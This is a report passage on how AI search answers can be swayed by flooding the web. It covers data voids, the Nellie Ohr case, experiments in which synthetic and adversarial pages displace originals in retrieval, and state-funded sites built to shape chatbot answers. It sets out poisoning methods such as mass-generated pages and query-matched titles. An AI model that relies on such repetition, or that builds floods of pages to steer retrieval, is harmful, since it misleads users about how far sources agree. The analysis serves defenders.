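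The lower half of the page may matter more when people read the results themselves than when an AI answers from them. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) showed 3,196 people pages of ten results about Covid-19 and asked them to choose one. The odds that someone clicked an accurate result fell by 16% with each step down the page, a much slower decline than 1/rank. If each rank counts for 0.84 times the one above it, the true side leads by 3.07 to 2.09 with the five weak pages and by 2.30 to 1.76 with the strong page. People who have to pick a result in an experiment may look further down than they would at home, so this probably overstates the value of the weak pages. A defender who cares about ordinary searches should still count the whole first page, while one who wants to change an AI answer should look mainly at the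 top few results.

### Nellie Ohr

Mannino and colleagues also replayed a real case. Nellie Ohr was married to a senior Justice Department official and worked as a researcher for Fusion GPS, the firm that commissioned a dossier of unverified claims about Donald Trump and Russia. Hardly anyone had written about her before mid-2017, when people who wanted to discredit the investigation into Trump's campaign began building a story around her. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy movement spread unverified material on Reddit and Twitter, and large conservative outlets picked up the story in 2018.

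The sociologist Francesca Tripodi told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2019 that the first seven search results for Ohr's name all led to conservative sources, because only conservative media were discussing the marriage.

Mannino and colleagues reconstructed how the results had changed by running Google searches limited to pages from before a given date, then moving the date forward month by month. Pages attacking the investigation were the first to fill the gap in the results. When other publishers began to challenge the story, both sides' pages rose in the rankings and took turns ranking higher until the results settled after about two years. The challengers did best when large news organisations joined them. Date-limited searches only approximate what people saw at the time, since some pages have no date and others have changed.

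For the replay, the team kept the 13 pages attacking the investigation in their observed order and rearranged the challengers' 19 pages. Publishing the strongest pages first would have kept the challengers ahead for more of the early turns. The actual order of their pages did about as well as a random one, probably because the publishers had not coordinated.

The case mixed truth and falsehood. FBI staff concluded in a 2019 analysis that Ohr had given Congress false testimony about the work, as the Washington Examiner's *Nellie Ohr made false statements to Congress about Trump-Russia investigation* reported when a senator released the document in 2025. Prosecutors had not charged Ohr. Anyone who answered the conspiracy theory by denying every connection between Ohr and the investigation would have published something false. For the same reason, if two children did have mild reactions to a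 vaccine, the clinic's page has to mention them.

The simulation can't show what an AI service would have told someone who asked about Ohr. It ends with a ranked list rather than a written answer, and a page at rank 30 adds a little to the mitigator's score but would probably add nothing to the answer. The simulation also can't show which of two conflicting claims a model would repeat, because the Wikipedia articles linked to optimism and pessimism don't contradict each other on a single fact. The simulated search engine did not remove near-copies or spam. The advice to publish the strongest page first probably applies to AI services too, because they depend even more on the top results, but Mannino and colleagues did not test this.

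### When to leave a claim alone

Doing nothing takes only the time needed to keep watch, and it avoids publicising a story that few people have heard. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared search interest in several rumours with the dates of news coverage. Every peak in searches came after some mainstream coverage. The clearest case was "crisis actor", a term that drew little search interest for years until a CNN interview apparently helped to cause a surge. Searchers could find accurate articles by the next morning, but many might never have come across the idea without the coverage.

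The same case also suggests that silence can do harm. Golebiewski and boyd had argued that a data void is generally harmless until something makes more people search for the term. EC and colleagues suspected that the quiet years did more harm, because the few people who searched then found nothing accurate and a community of believers grew. Their timelines show when people searched and when journalists published, but not what people came to believe, so they can't settle the disagreement.

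Experiments on searching give some support to the second view. In research described in Tech Policy Press' *New research suggests online search can increase belief in misinformation*, people rated false news articles, then searched online and rated them again. Of those who had correctly rated an article false, 17.6% changed their rating to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their rating to false. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information, according to the study's abstract, quoted by Nieman Lab. A parent who hears the rumour and looks it up could therefore end up believing it if the clinic has published nothing about it.

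EC and colleagues suggest weighing how many people the claim might reach, how likely they are to act on it soon, and how serious the consequences would be. The vaccine story reaches few people, but the consequences could be serious because some of them might skip a child's vaccination. The clinic's defender can also use the wording tests from the diagnosis. If the story appears only when someone asks about sick children and the March vaccines, most people who see it have already heard it. If it appears when a parent asks whether the clinic is safe, the AI service is spreading it to new people, and waiting is the wrong choice.

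A page on the clinic's own site carries much less risk than a press conference because people find the page only if they look for the story. The clinic could reasonably prepare that page while saying nothing in public.

### Asking for removal

Getting the source taken down is the most complete remedy when it works, because a service can't retrieve a page that no longer exists and the clinic doesn't have to keep publishing content to counter it. The clinic can write first to the author, then to the website or its host, explaining which statement is false and what proves it. A polite request costs almost nothing, a lawyer's letter costs more, and a lawsuit may cost more than the harm justifies.

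Removal fails when the author refuses, the host is out of reach or the statement is lawful opinion. It also fails when other sites have copied the story, so the defender should list the copies before writing to anyone. Even after a page is deleted, AI services can keep citing it for days.

### Illegal images

Sexual images posted without the subject's consent, and any sexual images of children, need a different approach, because burying them leaves the files online, where anyone with the link can open, save and repost them. If a concert photograph pushes such an image off the first screen, fewer people come across it, but people looking for it can still find it.

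Removal therefore has to start at once, and burying is at most a stopgap. The person reporting an image should record its web address and avoid saving a copy, because possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. StopNCII, a free service for adults, creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to find and block copies. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. A platform can also block searches for a victim's name, as X did for Taylor Swift, but this doesn't remove the files.

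These routes don't always work quickly. Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids* linked to an account of one woman's ordeal getting Microsoft to delete explicit images of her from its cloud storage.

### Asking the provider for a correction

A provider can change an AI answer without anyone publishing anything, and submitting a complaint through the service's feedback form is free. In January 2026, Google stopped showing AI Overviews for certain questions about liver blood tests after the Guardian reported that the answers could mislead patients. The Independent found that slightly different wording, such as "lft reference range", still produced an AI Overview, and Google said it was reviewing those examples. Some hours later, none of the variations described in Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* produced an AI Overview,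 though Google still offered to answer the same questions in its separate AI Mode.

The episode shows that a provider can act within hours, but that its correction may cover only the wording someone complained about. It took a national newspaper to get that response, and a clinic can't expect the same attention. The clinic should report several wordings at once and attach dated screenshots.

Legal pressure is slow and its results are uncertain. Yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes over false AI statements, found no judgment against an AI company by mid-November 2026. OpenAI won a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because the journalist who received the false answer had not believed it and Walters could not prove damage. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck, whose separate case against Google continues. A solar company and Google spent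 months litigating which court should hear the company's case against Google. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never did.

German courts have been more favourable to complainants. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own content, which makes the company liable when they are false. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times reported in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). By October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026). A clinic in Germany may therefore have a stronger case than one in the United States. But many of these disputes are about claims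 the AI itself made up, and a provider that repeated someone else's false page might defend itself differently.

### Warnings about poor results

If a provider won't correct an answer, it could at least warn people that little reliable information exists. Google once put three kinds of notice above its search results, for results that were irrelevant, changing quickly or low in quality. Robertson and colleagues found a notice on about 1% of the queries they tested, but at least 98% of those notices were about irrelevant results. The low-quality warning was rare, and on average 3.2% of the queries that showed it no longer did about four hours later. The warning never appeared when a query restricted the search to a particular website, so people spreading conspiracy theories could avoid it by linking to such searches. According to Platformer, adding quotation marks or a single letter to a query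 often removed it too.

Google confirmed to Platformer that it had dropped the low-quality warning, saying that better ranking had made the notice extremely rare and that many of the remaining ones were false alarms. The claim about better ranking is hard to accept, because Robertson and colleagues saw almost no improvement in the results. Google's point about false alarms is more persuasive, since a mistaken warning also does harm.

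Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured that harm in an experiment. They wrote a warning that the sources might be unreliable, similar to Google's low-quality notice, and placed it above the results. The warning lowered people's trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Google's own notice about quickly changing results had no measurable effect. The experiment had too few ratings of false results to show whether either warning reduced trust in them. For the clinic, a warning above the whole page could make parents doubt the inspector's report as well as the rumour. A warning attached only to the false page might avoid this, but the experiment did not test one.

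In the same experiments, only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked it, and seeing it did not reduce their trust in the accurate results around it. However, these people saw one blatant falsehood among nine accurate results, which is the opposite of a data void. Their good judgement depended on having accurate results to choose instead, which a warning can't provide.

### Publishing one good page

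When nothing reliable addresses the story, the best first step is usually to publish one accurate page on a site that AI services already search. Writing and checking the page takes a few hours, and it also helps people who use ordinary search. The first well-placed page seems to have most of the effect in this situation, so the clinic should concentrate on that page's quality and placement. The clinic's own site may be good enough, but a hospital's or health department's would be better.

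The page has to use the words people search for when they ask about the story. Tripodi compared two Google searches about an advert in Virginia's 2017 governor's race, which accused Ralph Northam of approving $1.4 million in public money for a fake Chinese company. A search for "Northam fake Chinese company" returned the accusation alongside a fact-check. When Tripodi added "$1.4 million", the figure the adverts repeated, every result came from conservative sources. A clinic that publishes only "Our vaccines are safe" could likewise miss parents who search for the details they have heard. Its page should mention those details, such as the March vaccines and the twelve children, and state plainly what happened.

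Google announced in June 2025 that it would stop using ClaimReview, a tagging system that helped search engines find and display fact-checks (Full Fact, *The web just got a little harder to trust*, 2025). Full Fact argued that this would make reliable information harder to find. Google told fact-checkers that its tests showed no effect on rankings or traffic, according to Poynter (2025). Either way, the clinic has little reason to pay someone to add the tags for Google Search.

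Wikipedia is an attractive place to fill a gap because search engines draw on it heavily. In *Data Voids and Echo Chambers*, Tripodi and Moeller describe how missing information there can create voids that people exploit for political or commercial ends. But a small clinic may not qualify for an article, and Wikipedia strongly discourages people from writing about their own organisations. An article can also be vandalised. EC and colleagues found that people tried to vandalise the "crisis actor" article so often after the Parkland shooting that Wikipedia restricted who could edit it. The clinic would do better to publish good evidence elsewhere, which an independent editor could then cite.

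One page fails if the service doesn't find it or gives more weight to the hostile pages. It can also fail with readers who don't believe the clinic. EC and colleagues ended their study by asking whether some voids lack trust rather than information. A parent who suspects a cover-up has little reason to accept the clinic's denial.

### Bringing in other publishers

Independent publishers can help with both problems. Readers trust the health department, a local newspaper and a paediatricians' association for different reasons, and an AI service that doesn't cite one of their sites may cite another. Mannino and colleagues recommend that people countering a harmful claim form consortia, link to each other's pages and seek support from influential organisations.

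Coordinating the three publishers takes weeks of phone calls, and the clinic has to give up control of what they write for the method to work. If all three publish the clinic's press release, a search system may treat the pages as copies, and readers get only the clinic's version. Each publisher should check the evidence itself and write its own account, including anything unflattering to the clinic. The clinic should also disclose that it asked them to look into the story.

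The Ohr replay suggests approaching the most influential publisher first, especially while a story is spreading. For a clinic, this is often the health department, which can be slow to respond. In the meantime, the clinic should publish its own page, which costs little and gives other publishers something to check.

A coalition makes sense when the story appears in answers to general questions about the clinic, or when tests show that the first page isn't enough. It fails when the partners have no evidence beyond the clinic's word, or when they publish after most parents have made up their minds. It is excessive for a rumour that three people have asked about.

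### Checking whether it worked

The check has to begin before the clinic publishes anything, because nobody can collect earlier AI answers afterwards. The defender could choose five questions, some neutral and some leading, and put them to the four AI services parents are most likely to use. Asking each question four times, in new conversations spread over a week, gives 20 answers per service. The wording, language and location should stay the same throughout.

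The second round repeats the same questions after publication. Someone who doesn't know which round each answer came from should judge whether it repeats the story. Suppose one service repeated it in 12 of 20 answers before publication and 4 of 20 after. If nothing had really changed, luck would produce a gap at least that large in about 2% of such comparisons. If the fall were only from 12 to 9, luck would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Both figures depend on the answers being independent, and they aren't quite, so the uncertainty is somewhat greater.

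A large fall could still have another cause, such as an update to the model, so the defender needs a comparison, as in the test for training effects. This could be a similar but unanswered false story about a clinic in another town.

The defender should count each service's answers separately, because an average can hide a failure. If three services drop the story and the fourth repeats it in every answer, parents who use the fourth are no better off. The defender should also record whether each answer cites the new page. A service that never cites the page may not have found it, but publishing more copies is unlikely to help if a service cites the page and still repeats the story.

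Finally, before publishing, the defender should set a stopping date, such as eight weeks after publication, and write down what result would count as success. Without a date, the defender may be tempted to keep adding pages and testing until one good answer turns up. If the target has been met by that date, the defender can stop publishing and repeat the test once a quarter in case the effect fades. If it hasn't, the defender should check the sources cited in the AI answers to find out what went wrong before publishing anything else.

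## How counter-flooding does damage and how the damage shows

If the clinic's defender asks AI services only about the vaccine story, they will see whether the story is fading but miss that good advice on fevers has dropped out of the answer to a related question, or that ten reassuring pages all rest on one inspector's visit. Much of the harm from counter-flooding affects other questions and other publishers, so the defender has to look for it separately.

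### Useful pages pushed out

A retrieved set holds only a few pages, so a page that enters it usually pushes another out. The displaced page may be the false one, but it may also be one that people needed, as when the black squares of Blackout Tuesday buried protesters' practical posts.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim of the South Korean search company Naver measured how quickly new pages displace old ones. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from a public benchmark and built three pools of documents.

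The original pool held the ten pages Google returned for each question, 10,000 in all. A language model compared each page with the known answer and rated 52% of the pages correct.

For the synthetic pool, a small model wrote 20 new pages per question, each combining a random selection of the originals. The researchers told it to write like a search-optimisation specialist and gave it distinctive keywords from the originals. The judge rated 67% of these pages correct, a higher share than in the original pool.

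To imitate deliberate pollution, the researchers built the adversarial pool from clickbait drafts written without reference to the originals, then had a model replace names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. 38% of these pages still matched the known answer.

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues added synthetic pages to each question's ten originals, one at a time, until there were 20. Two ranking programs chose the top ten pages. One was BM25, a standard method that scores pages by the words they share with the question, and the other was a language model. A model then wrote an answer from those ten pages.

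| Synthetic pages added to ten originals | Synthetic share of the top ten (BM25) | Synthetic share of the top ten (model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

By the end, only about two of the ten original pages remained in the top ten. Most of this drop came from the number of pages added, because a random choice of ten from the thirty pages would have kept 3.3 originals on average. The rest came from the rankers placing synthetic pages above originals. The language model may have ranked text in its own style higher, since the same model wrote the pages, but BM25, which only matches words, ended at almost the same share.

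In this experiment, the adversarial pages displaced far fewer originals than the same number of polished, mostly accurate pages, which pushed out about eight in ten. Twenty adversarial pages in the pool took 19% of the top ten under BM25 and less than 0.1% under the model, and the answers hardly ever cited them.

Yu and colleagues concluded that adversarial pages lower the quality of answers whichever ranker a system uses, but their figures don't support this. Accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Under the model ranker, it varied between 66.6% and 69.0% even though almost no adversarial pages got into the results, so changes of two points seem to occur by chance. False pages written as carefully as the synthetic ones could do much better. The ordinary false passages that Zou and colleagues planted took about half the retrieved places.

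The defender can check for displacement by saving the pages that AI services cite for ten related questions, such as what to do about a fever after a jab, and asking the same questions again a few weeks after publishing. Citations come and go anyway, so one missing page means little. The evidence is stronger if the clinic's new pages have replaced a health authority's advice in repeated answers, while citations for unrelated questions have changed much less. Merging or withdrawing some of the new pages may then bring the authority's advice back into the answers, though not immediately, because services can keep citing deleted pages.

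### Right answers from fewer sources

In the main experiment, accuracy barely changed while the original pages disappeared, a state Yu and colleagues call "deceptively healthy". They inferred the loss of source variety from the synthetic share and did not count independent sources. The inference is reasonable because the model built its pages from the same ten originals, so it could rearrange their contents but had no new observations to add. The top ten may have kept most of the information in the originals, but it lost pages whose authors had worked separately.

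An accuracy test can miss this loss for two reasons. First, the synthetic pages were correct more often than the pages they replaced, which could offset any harm. Second, the extra correct pages probably repeated information the answering model already had. If the rankers' choices were typical of each pool, the share of correct pages in the top ten rose from 52% to about 64%, yet the answers hardly improved.

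The other reason is that a copy works as well as an independent report whenever the source it copies is right, so nobody would notice a difference in those cases. Suppose an AI system reads five pages about the clinic, each wrong one time in five, and follows the majority. If five authors checked the facts separately, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If three of the five pages copy one report, the majority is wrong whenever that report is wrong, or 20% of the time.

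The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is the website that published half a million words in nine days with Israeli government money. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) relays the Guardian's count that the site cited a single 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments 454 times, across 88 of its 124 reports. An AI service that retrieved five of those 88 reports could list five sources for a claim that rests on one study.

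Hanover itself has warned against counting sources. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes a report on food supplies in Gaza in which Hanover argues that a seventh organisation stating the same conclusion doesn't change the kind of evidence available. The warning is sound when organisations repeat one another, but much weaker when each has gathered its own evidence, even if they all use similar methods.

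The defender can detect pages that only appear independent by tracing each one back to someone who saw the evidence firsthand. If forty pages all trace back to one inspection, they count as one source. Shared misprints and groups of pages that cite only each other are useful clues.

### Rebuttals that carry the rumour

A page that refutes a rumour usually has to repeat it, and because systems index long pages in passages, the model may receive only the passage that repeats the rumour. If the clinic's page retells the story for three paragraphs and gives the inspector's findings in the fourth, the opening may best match a parent's question but contain nothing that refutes the story. A hundred volunteers who follow the same outline would add a hundred such passages. The shortened Newsweek headline after the Sutherland Springs shooting did the same kind of harm in ordinary search.

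Writers can reduce the risk by putting the correction in the same sentence as the claim, in the title as well as the text, so that no passage contains only the rumour. The clearest sign of damage is an AI answer that cites the clinic's own page and still repeats the rumour as fact. The defender can also search for a distinctive phrase from the rumour and read the excerpts under the results. If most of the results now come from the clinic's supporters and half the excerpts leave out the correction, the campaign is helping to spread the rumour.

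### Rules on mass production, and who gets caught

Search companies' rules against floods are largely about how and why someone made the pages. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether software, people or both produced them.

A year later, Google changed its general definition of spam from web content designed to deceive users or manipulate rankings to "techniques" used for those purposes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025). This small edit makes the method the offence. Google's guidance on AI-written pages warns against generating many of them "without adding value for users". Its spam policies also prohibit doorway pages, which publishers create to rank for specific, similar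 searches.

Microsoft puts more weight on supervision. Its search engine Bing used to treat machine-generated content in general as a problem, but its 2026 guidelines target machine-generated content that nobody has edited, which Bing may leave out of its index, according to Search Engine Journal. The same guidelines advise publishers who want to be a source for AI answers to state facts directly, use names consistently and keep each page to one topic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* adds that the guidelines now cover Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and that a site Bing considers spammy can lose its ranking or its listing. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* sets stricter requirements for publishers who supply its news portal, covering human oversight, originality, AI disclosure and bylines.

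Accuracy matters under these rules, but accurate content can still break them. Publishing a thousand copies of a true statement could break Google's rule on scaled content and Bing's rule on unedited content. Neither rule would prohibit a single, carefully written false page, although other policies might.

Filters that enforce such rules can also catch honest publishers. Pathak and Sharma found that honest uploads on a niche topic can look just like an attack. Yu and colleagues propose filters that flag fluent text with few attributed sources, which could include a clinic's plain statement that nobody fell ill. A clinic that writes a separate page for every wording of the rumour also risks creating something close to doorway pages. A flood by the clinic's supporters could therefore make a search engine distrust other small sites on the same subject, even those that took no part in the flood.

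Publishers usually discover the damage from their traffic. *Bing-specific >95% impressions collapse on 2026-05-16* (2026), a complaint that a website's owners posted on Microsoft's support site, reports that their site appeared in about 1,160 Bing results a day until mid-May, then in 54, then in no more than 33. Its appearances on Google had not changed. Nobody has verified the complaint or established the cause. Still, a sudden fall in only one search engine suggests a change at that engine, since a loss of public interest would probably affect others too. The clinic should watch for this on its own site and ask other local publishers whether they have seen it.

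### Opponents who publish more

People who want the false story to spread can respond to new pages with more of their own. Suppose ten pages promote the story, ten refute it and two neutral pages explain the side effects of vaccines. If an AI system reads five of these pages at random, it will read an average of 0.45 neutral pages. If each side then publishes a hundred pages, neither gains on the other, but the average number of neutral pages read falls to 0.05. This harms the publisher of the neutral pages, who took no part in the contest, and parents who wanted to know about side effects.

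A dated list of hostile pages helps show whether this is happening. If six appear in the fortnight after the clinic publishes, following two months with none, and several quote the clinic's page, the clinic probably provoked them. If the new pages don't mention the clinic's response, the rumour may have been growing anyway. Opponents may also switch to different wording, as white nationalists did when coverage improved the results for "black on white crime", so the list should include new phrases.

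### Campaigns presented as correction

Both sides in such a contest can believe they are correcting the record. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, thought AI platforms were drawing mainly on anti-Israel material. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, set out to change that for the Israeli government with a group of websites. The contract was worth $46.5 million, according to Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which carries the opening of an investigation by the news site Drop Site. Most of the sites had a few hundred visitors a month.

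In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale denied running a foreign influence campaign and said the firm was addressing "demonstrably false claims by Iran". A June 2026 filing with the Justice Department, under the registration that covers one of the sites, describes the purpose as a national campaign against antisemitism. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew helped design the content, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that the aim was to make the facts "eligible" for inclusion in an answer.

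The contract calls for websites and content that deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", and changes in people's sentiment are one measure of performance. The Examiner counted at least 11 sites, each with its own name and identity, such as a fact-checking service or a research platform on radical groups. Each site states that Clock Tower X runs it for Israel.

Reports disagree about whether it worked. Parscale's team told Axios that it had worked but would not release data. Axios got no citations of the sites from ChatGPT, and the Examiner got none from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Drop Site's investigation found more influence. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of it, *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, Copilot and Gemini in particular had learned from the sites, and other chatbots often cited them without mentioning who was behind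 them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* that Common Crawl captured the sites' pages 912 times in the first half of 2026. The captures show that the material was available for training, but not that it changed a model.

Hanover came later and relied more on volume. Piro, an American media company, created it while working for Israel's government advertising agency through Havas, a French communications group. Politico reported the connection on 14 August. Almost every report has a title that a person might type into a chatbot, and 73 of the 124 reports came out in two days. 404 Media found a file on the site meant to make the site easier for language models to read, and an AI-detection tool classified all three articles tested as machine-written.

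Some coverage overstates what is known about the cost. Piro's registration papers with the US Justice Department, *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), include a $900,000 work order for a "digital storytelling pilot", of which $400,000 is for video production. The Jerusalem Post found another order, dated 20 July, for $100,000 of "fact-based content", which sounds much more like Hanover. The filings don't tie either sum to the institute alone or show that anyone paid the full amount.

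Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, told Politico that the job was to "counter misinformation about Israel with verifiable information". Hanover acknowledges the government funding and, for that reason, doesn't call itself independent or neutral. Antipov reports that the site added a section on funding after the first press stories, assuring readers that the sponsor doesn't choose topics, see drafts or approve conclusions. If the July work order covers Hanover, that assurance is hard to reconcile with it, because the order provides for content on subjects that the client and Israel's foreign ministry identify.

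Much of the criticism is about how the reports select and present facts, and less is about invented ones. The reports cite the United Nations, the World Bank and Amnesty International, and at least one contradicts an argument made by Israel's prime minister. But 20 of them answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has given a final verdict. Even when that is accurate, it can steer a reader who never sees the evidence behind the accusation. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that the site was "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank.

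There was probably no gap for all of this to fill. The Hanover Institute's *We Measured the Same Antisemitic Conspiracy in Search and in the Feed* (2026) found that the top search results already debunked the conspiracy theory it studied, while a believers' forum mostly endorsed it. More web pages would do little for people who get the theory from the forum.

Tests of Hanover's effect have been small, with inconsistent results. ChatGPT cited it in Politico's tests, and Perplexity relied heavily on it when The Jerusalem Post asked whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world. Claude and Gemini did not cite it. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) reports that none of three chatbots, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, used it for similar questions. These results may reflect chance, the wording of the questions or the date they were asked.

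The work continued after it was exposed. The Justice Department's register lists 16 filings of Piro's material on 23 August, nine days after Politico's story, and more in September. Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, then reported another Israeli-funded website that seemed to be built for AI answers. Exposure did lead to news articles about the campaign, which its planners presumably didn't want. In a test that Antipov describes, ChatGPT found several Hanover reports but warned the user about the dispute over the site's origin and funding.

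### Whether true content can poison

Parscale and Rosenberg both base their defence on accuracy. The general argument is that true content published openly can't be poisoning, because AI companies choose what their systems retrieve, anyone can read and challenge the pages, and a rule against publishing facts to influence answers would condemn every health agency with a website.

The opposing argument is that any coordinated attempt to dominate retrieval corrupts it. People take an AI answer as a summary of what different sources have found. If one party supplied most of those sources, the answer misrepresents how much agreement exists, even when each sentence in it is true.

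The definition of corpus poisoning doesn't settle which argument is right, because an attacker can plant true documents as well as false ones. The answer depends on who counts as an attacker, which is the point in dispute. Three cases show where each argument fails.

If a health agency investigates the vaccine story and publishes the only page about it, that page may determine every answer on the subject. Although the page dominates retrieval, it doesn't seem to corrupt anything, because there was no other evidence for it to displace. Dominating retrieval therefore can't be wrong in itself. Nor does it become wrong if the agency coordinates with others by asking a hospital and a newspaper to examine the evidence too.

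A campaign by a hundred volunteers is harder to judge. Suppose a clinic asks a hundred parents whose children had the March vaccines to write about what happened. The campaign is coordinated, but it adds a hundred observations that nobody had published before, and a ban on coordination would lose them. Even if every account is true, the collection can mislead if the clinic is selective about whom it asks. If 20 of 400 vaccinated children had a mild fever, a hundred accounts chosen at random would include about five fevers, and the chance of including none is about 0.3%. A hundred accounts without a single fever would therefore suggest that the clinic had asked only satisfied parents.

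The truth of a statement does not justify publishing a thousand generated copies of it. Copies after the first add nothing, and they work only if a system wrongly counts repetition as agreement. A thousand copies of a false statement would work equally well, so a system swayed by repetition has become less able to tell true statements from false ones. Anyone who publishes the copies is also assuming that the statement is certain to be right. If the inspector later revises a figure and the clinic manages to correct 98% of the copies, 20 wrong ones remain, enough to fill a retrieved set of five four times over.

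| | One page from a health agency | A hundred volunteers' own accounts | A thousand generated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | As good as the investigation | Each can be true while the selection misleads | True until the facts change |
| Disclosure | The agency puts its name to the page | Depends on whether the writers mention who asked them | A label may never reach the AI answer |
| Independence | One source, counted once | Up to a hundred witnesses | One source, counted up to a thousand times |
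| Added information | The findings | What each family saw | None after the first copy |
| Reversibility | One correction | A hundred separate corrections | A thousand, perhaps on sites the clinic doesn't control |

Truth is the one criterion that the others can't make up for. The impression a collection gives has to be true, as well as its individual sentences. Disclosure has to be in the text that an AI system is likely to retrieve. A line at the foot of the page satisfies American law on foreign agents, but chatbots have cited Parscale's sites without repeating it. Whether another page should count as another source depends on its independence and the information it adds. To keep its work reversible, a publisher shouldn't put out more pages than it could find and correct.

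One test of independence and disclosure is whether the pages would have the same effect if the AI system could identify who was behind each one and counted every source once. The agency's page passes. The volunteers' accounts pass if the clinic invited every family and each account mentions the invitation. The thousand copies fail because they would count as one page. True content that passes this test is counter-publishing, an answer whose influence comes from what it adds. "Poisoning" is a fair word for content whose effect depends on a system miscounting sources or failing to identify who supplied them, even if every sentence is accurate.

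Parscale's network does poorly on this test, since its 11 identities would count as one government client. Hanover is a closer case because it names its funder, publishes under one name, and has some original studies. But its 124 reports would lose much of their apparent weight if a service treated them as one publisher's work and traced their repeated citations to the same study. If the service also told users who paid for the reports, the remainder would be ordinary government advocacy, which people can judge as such.
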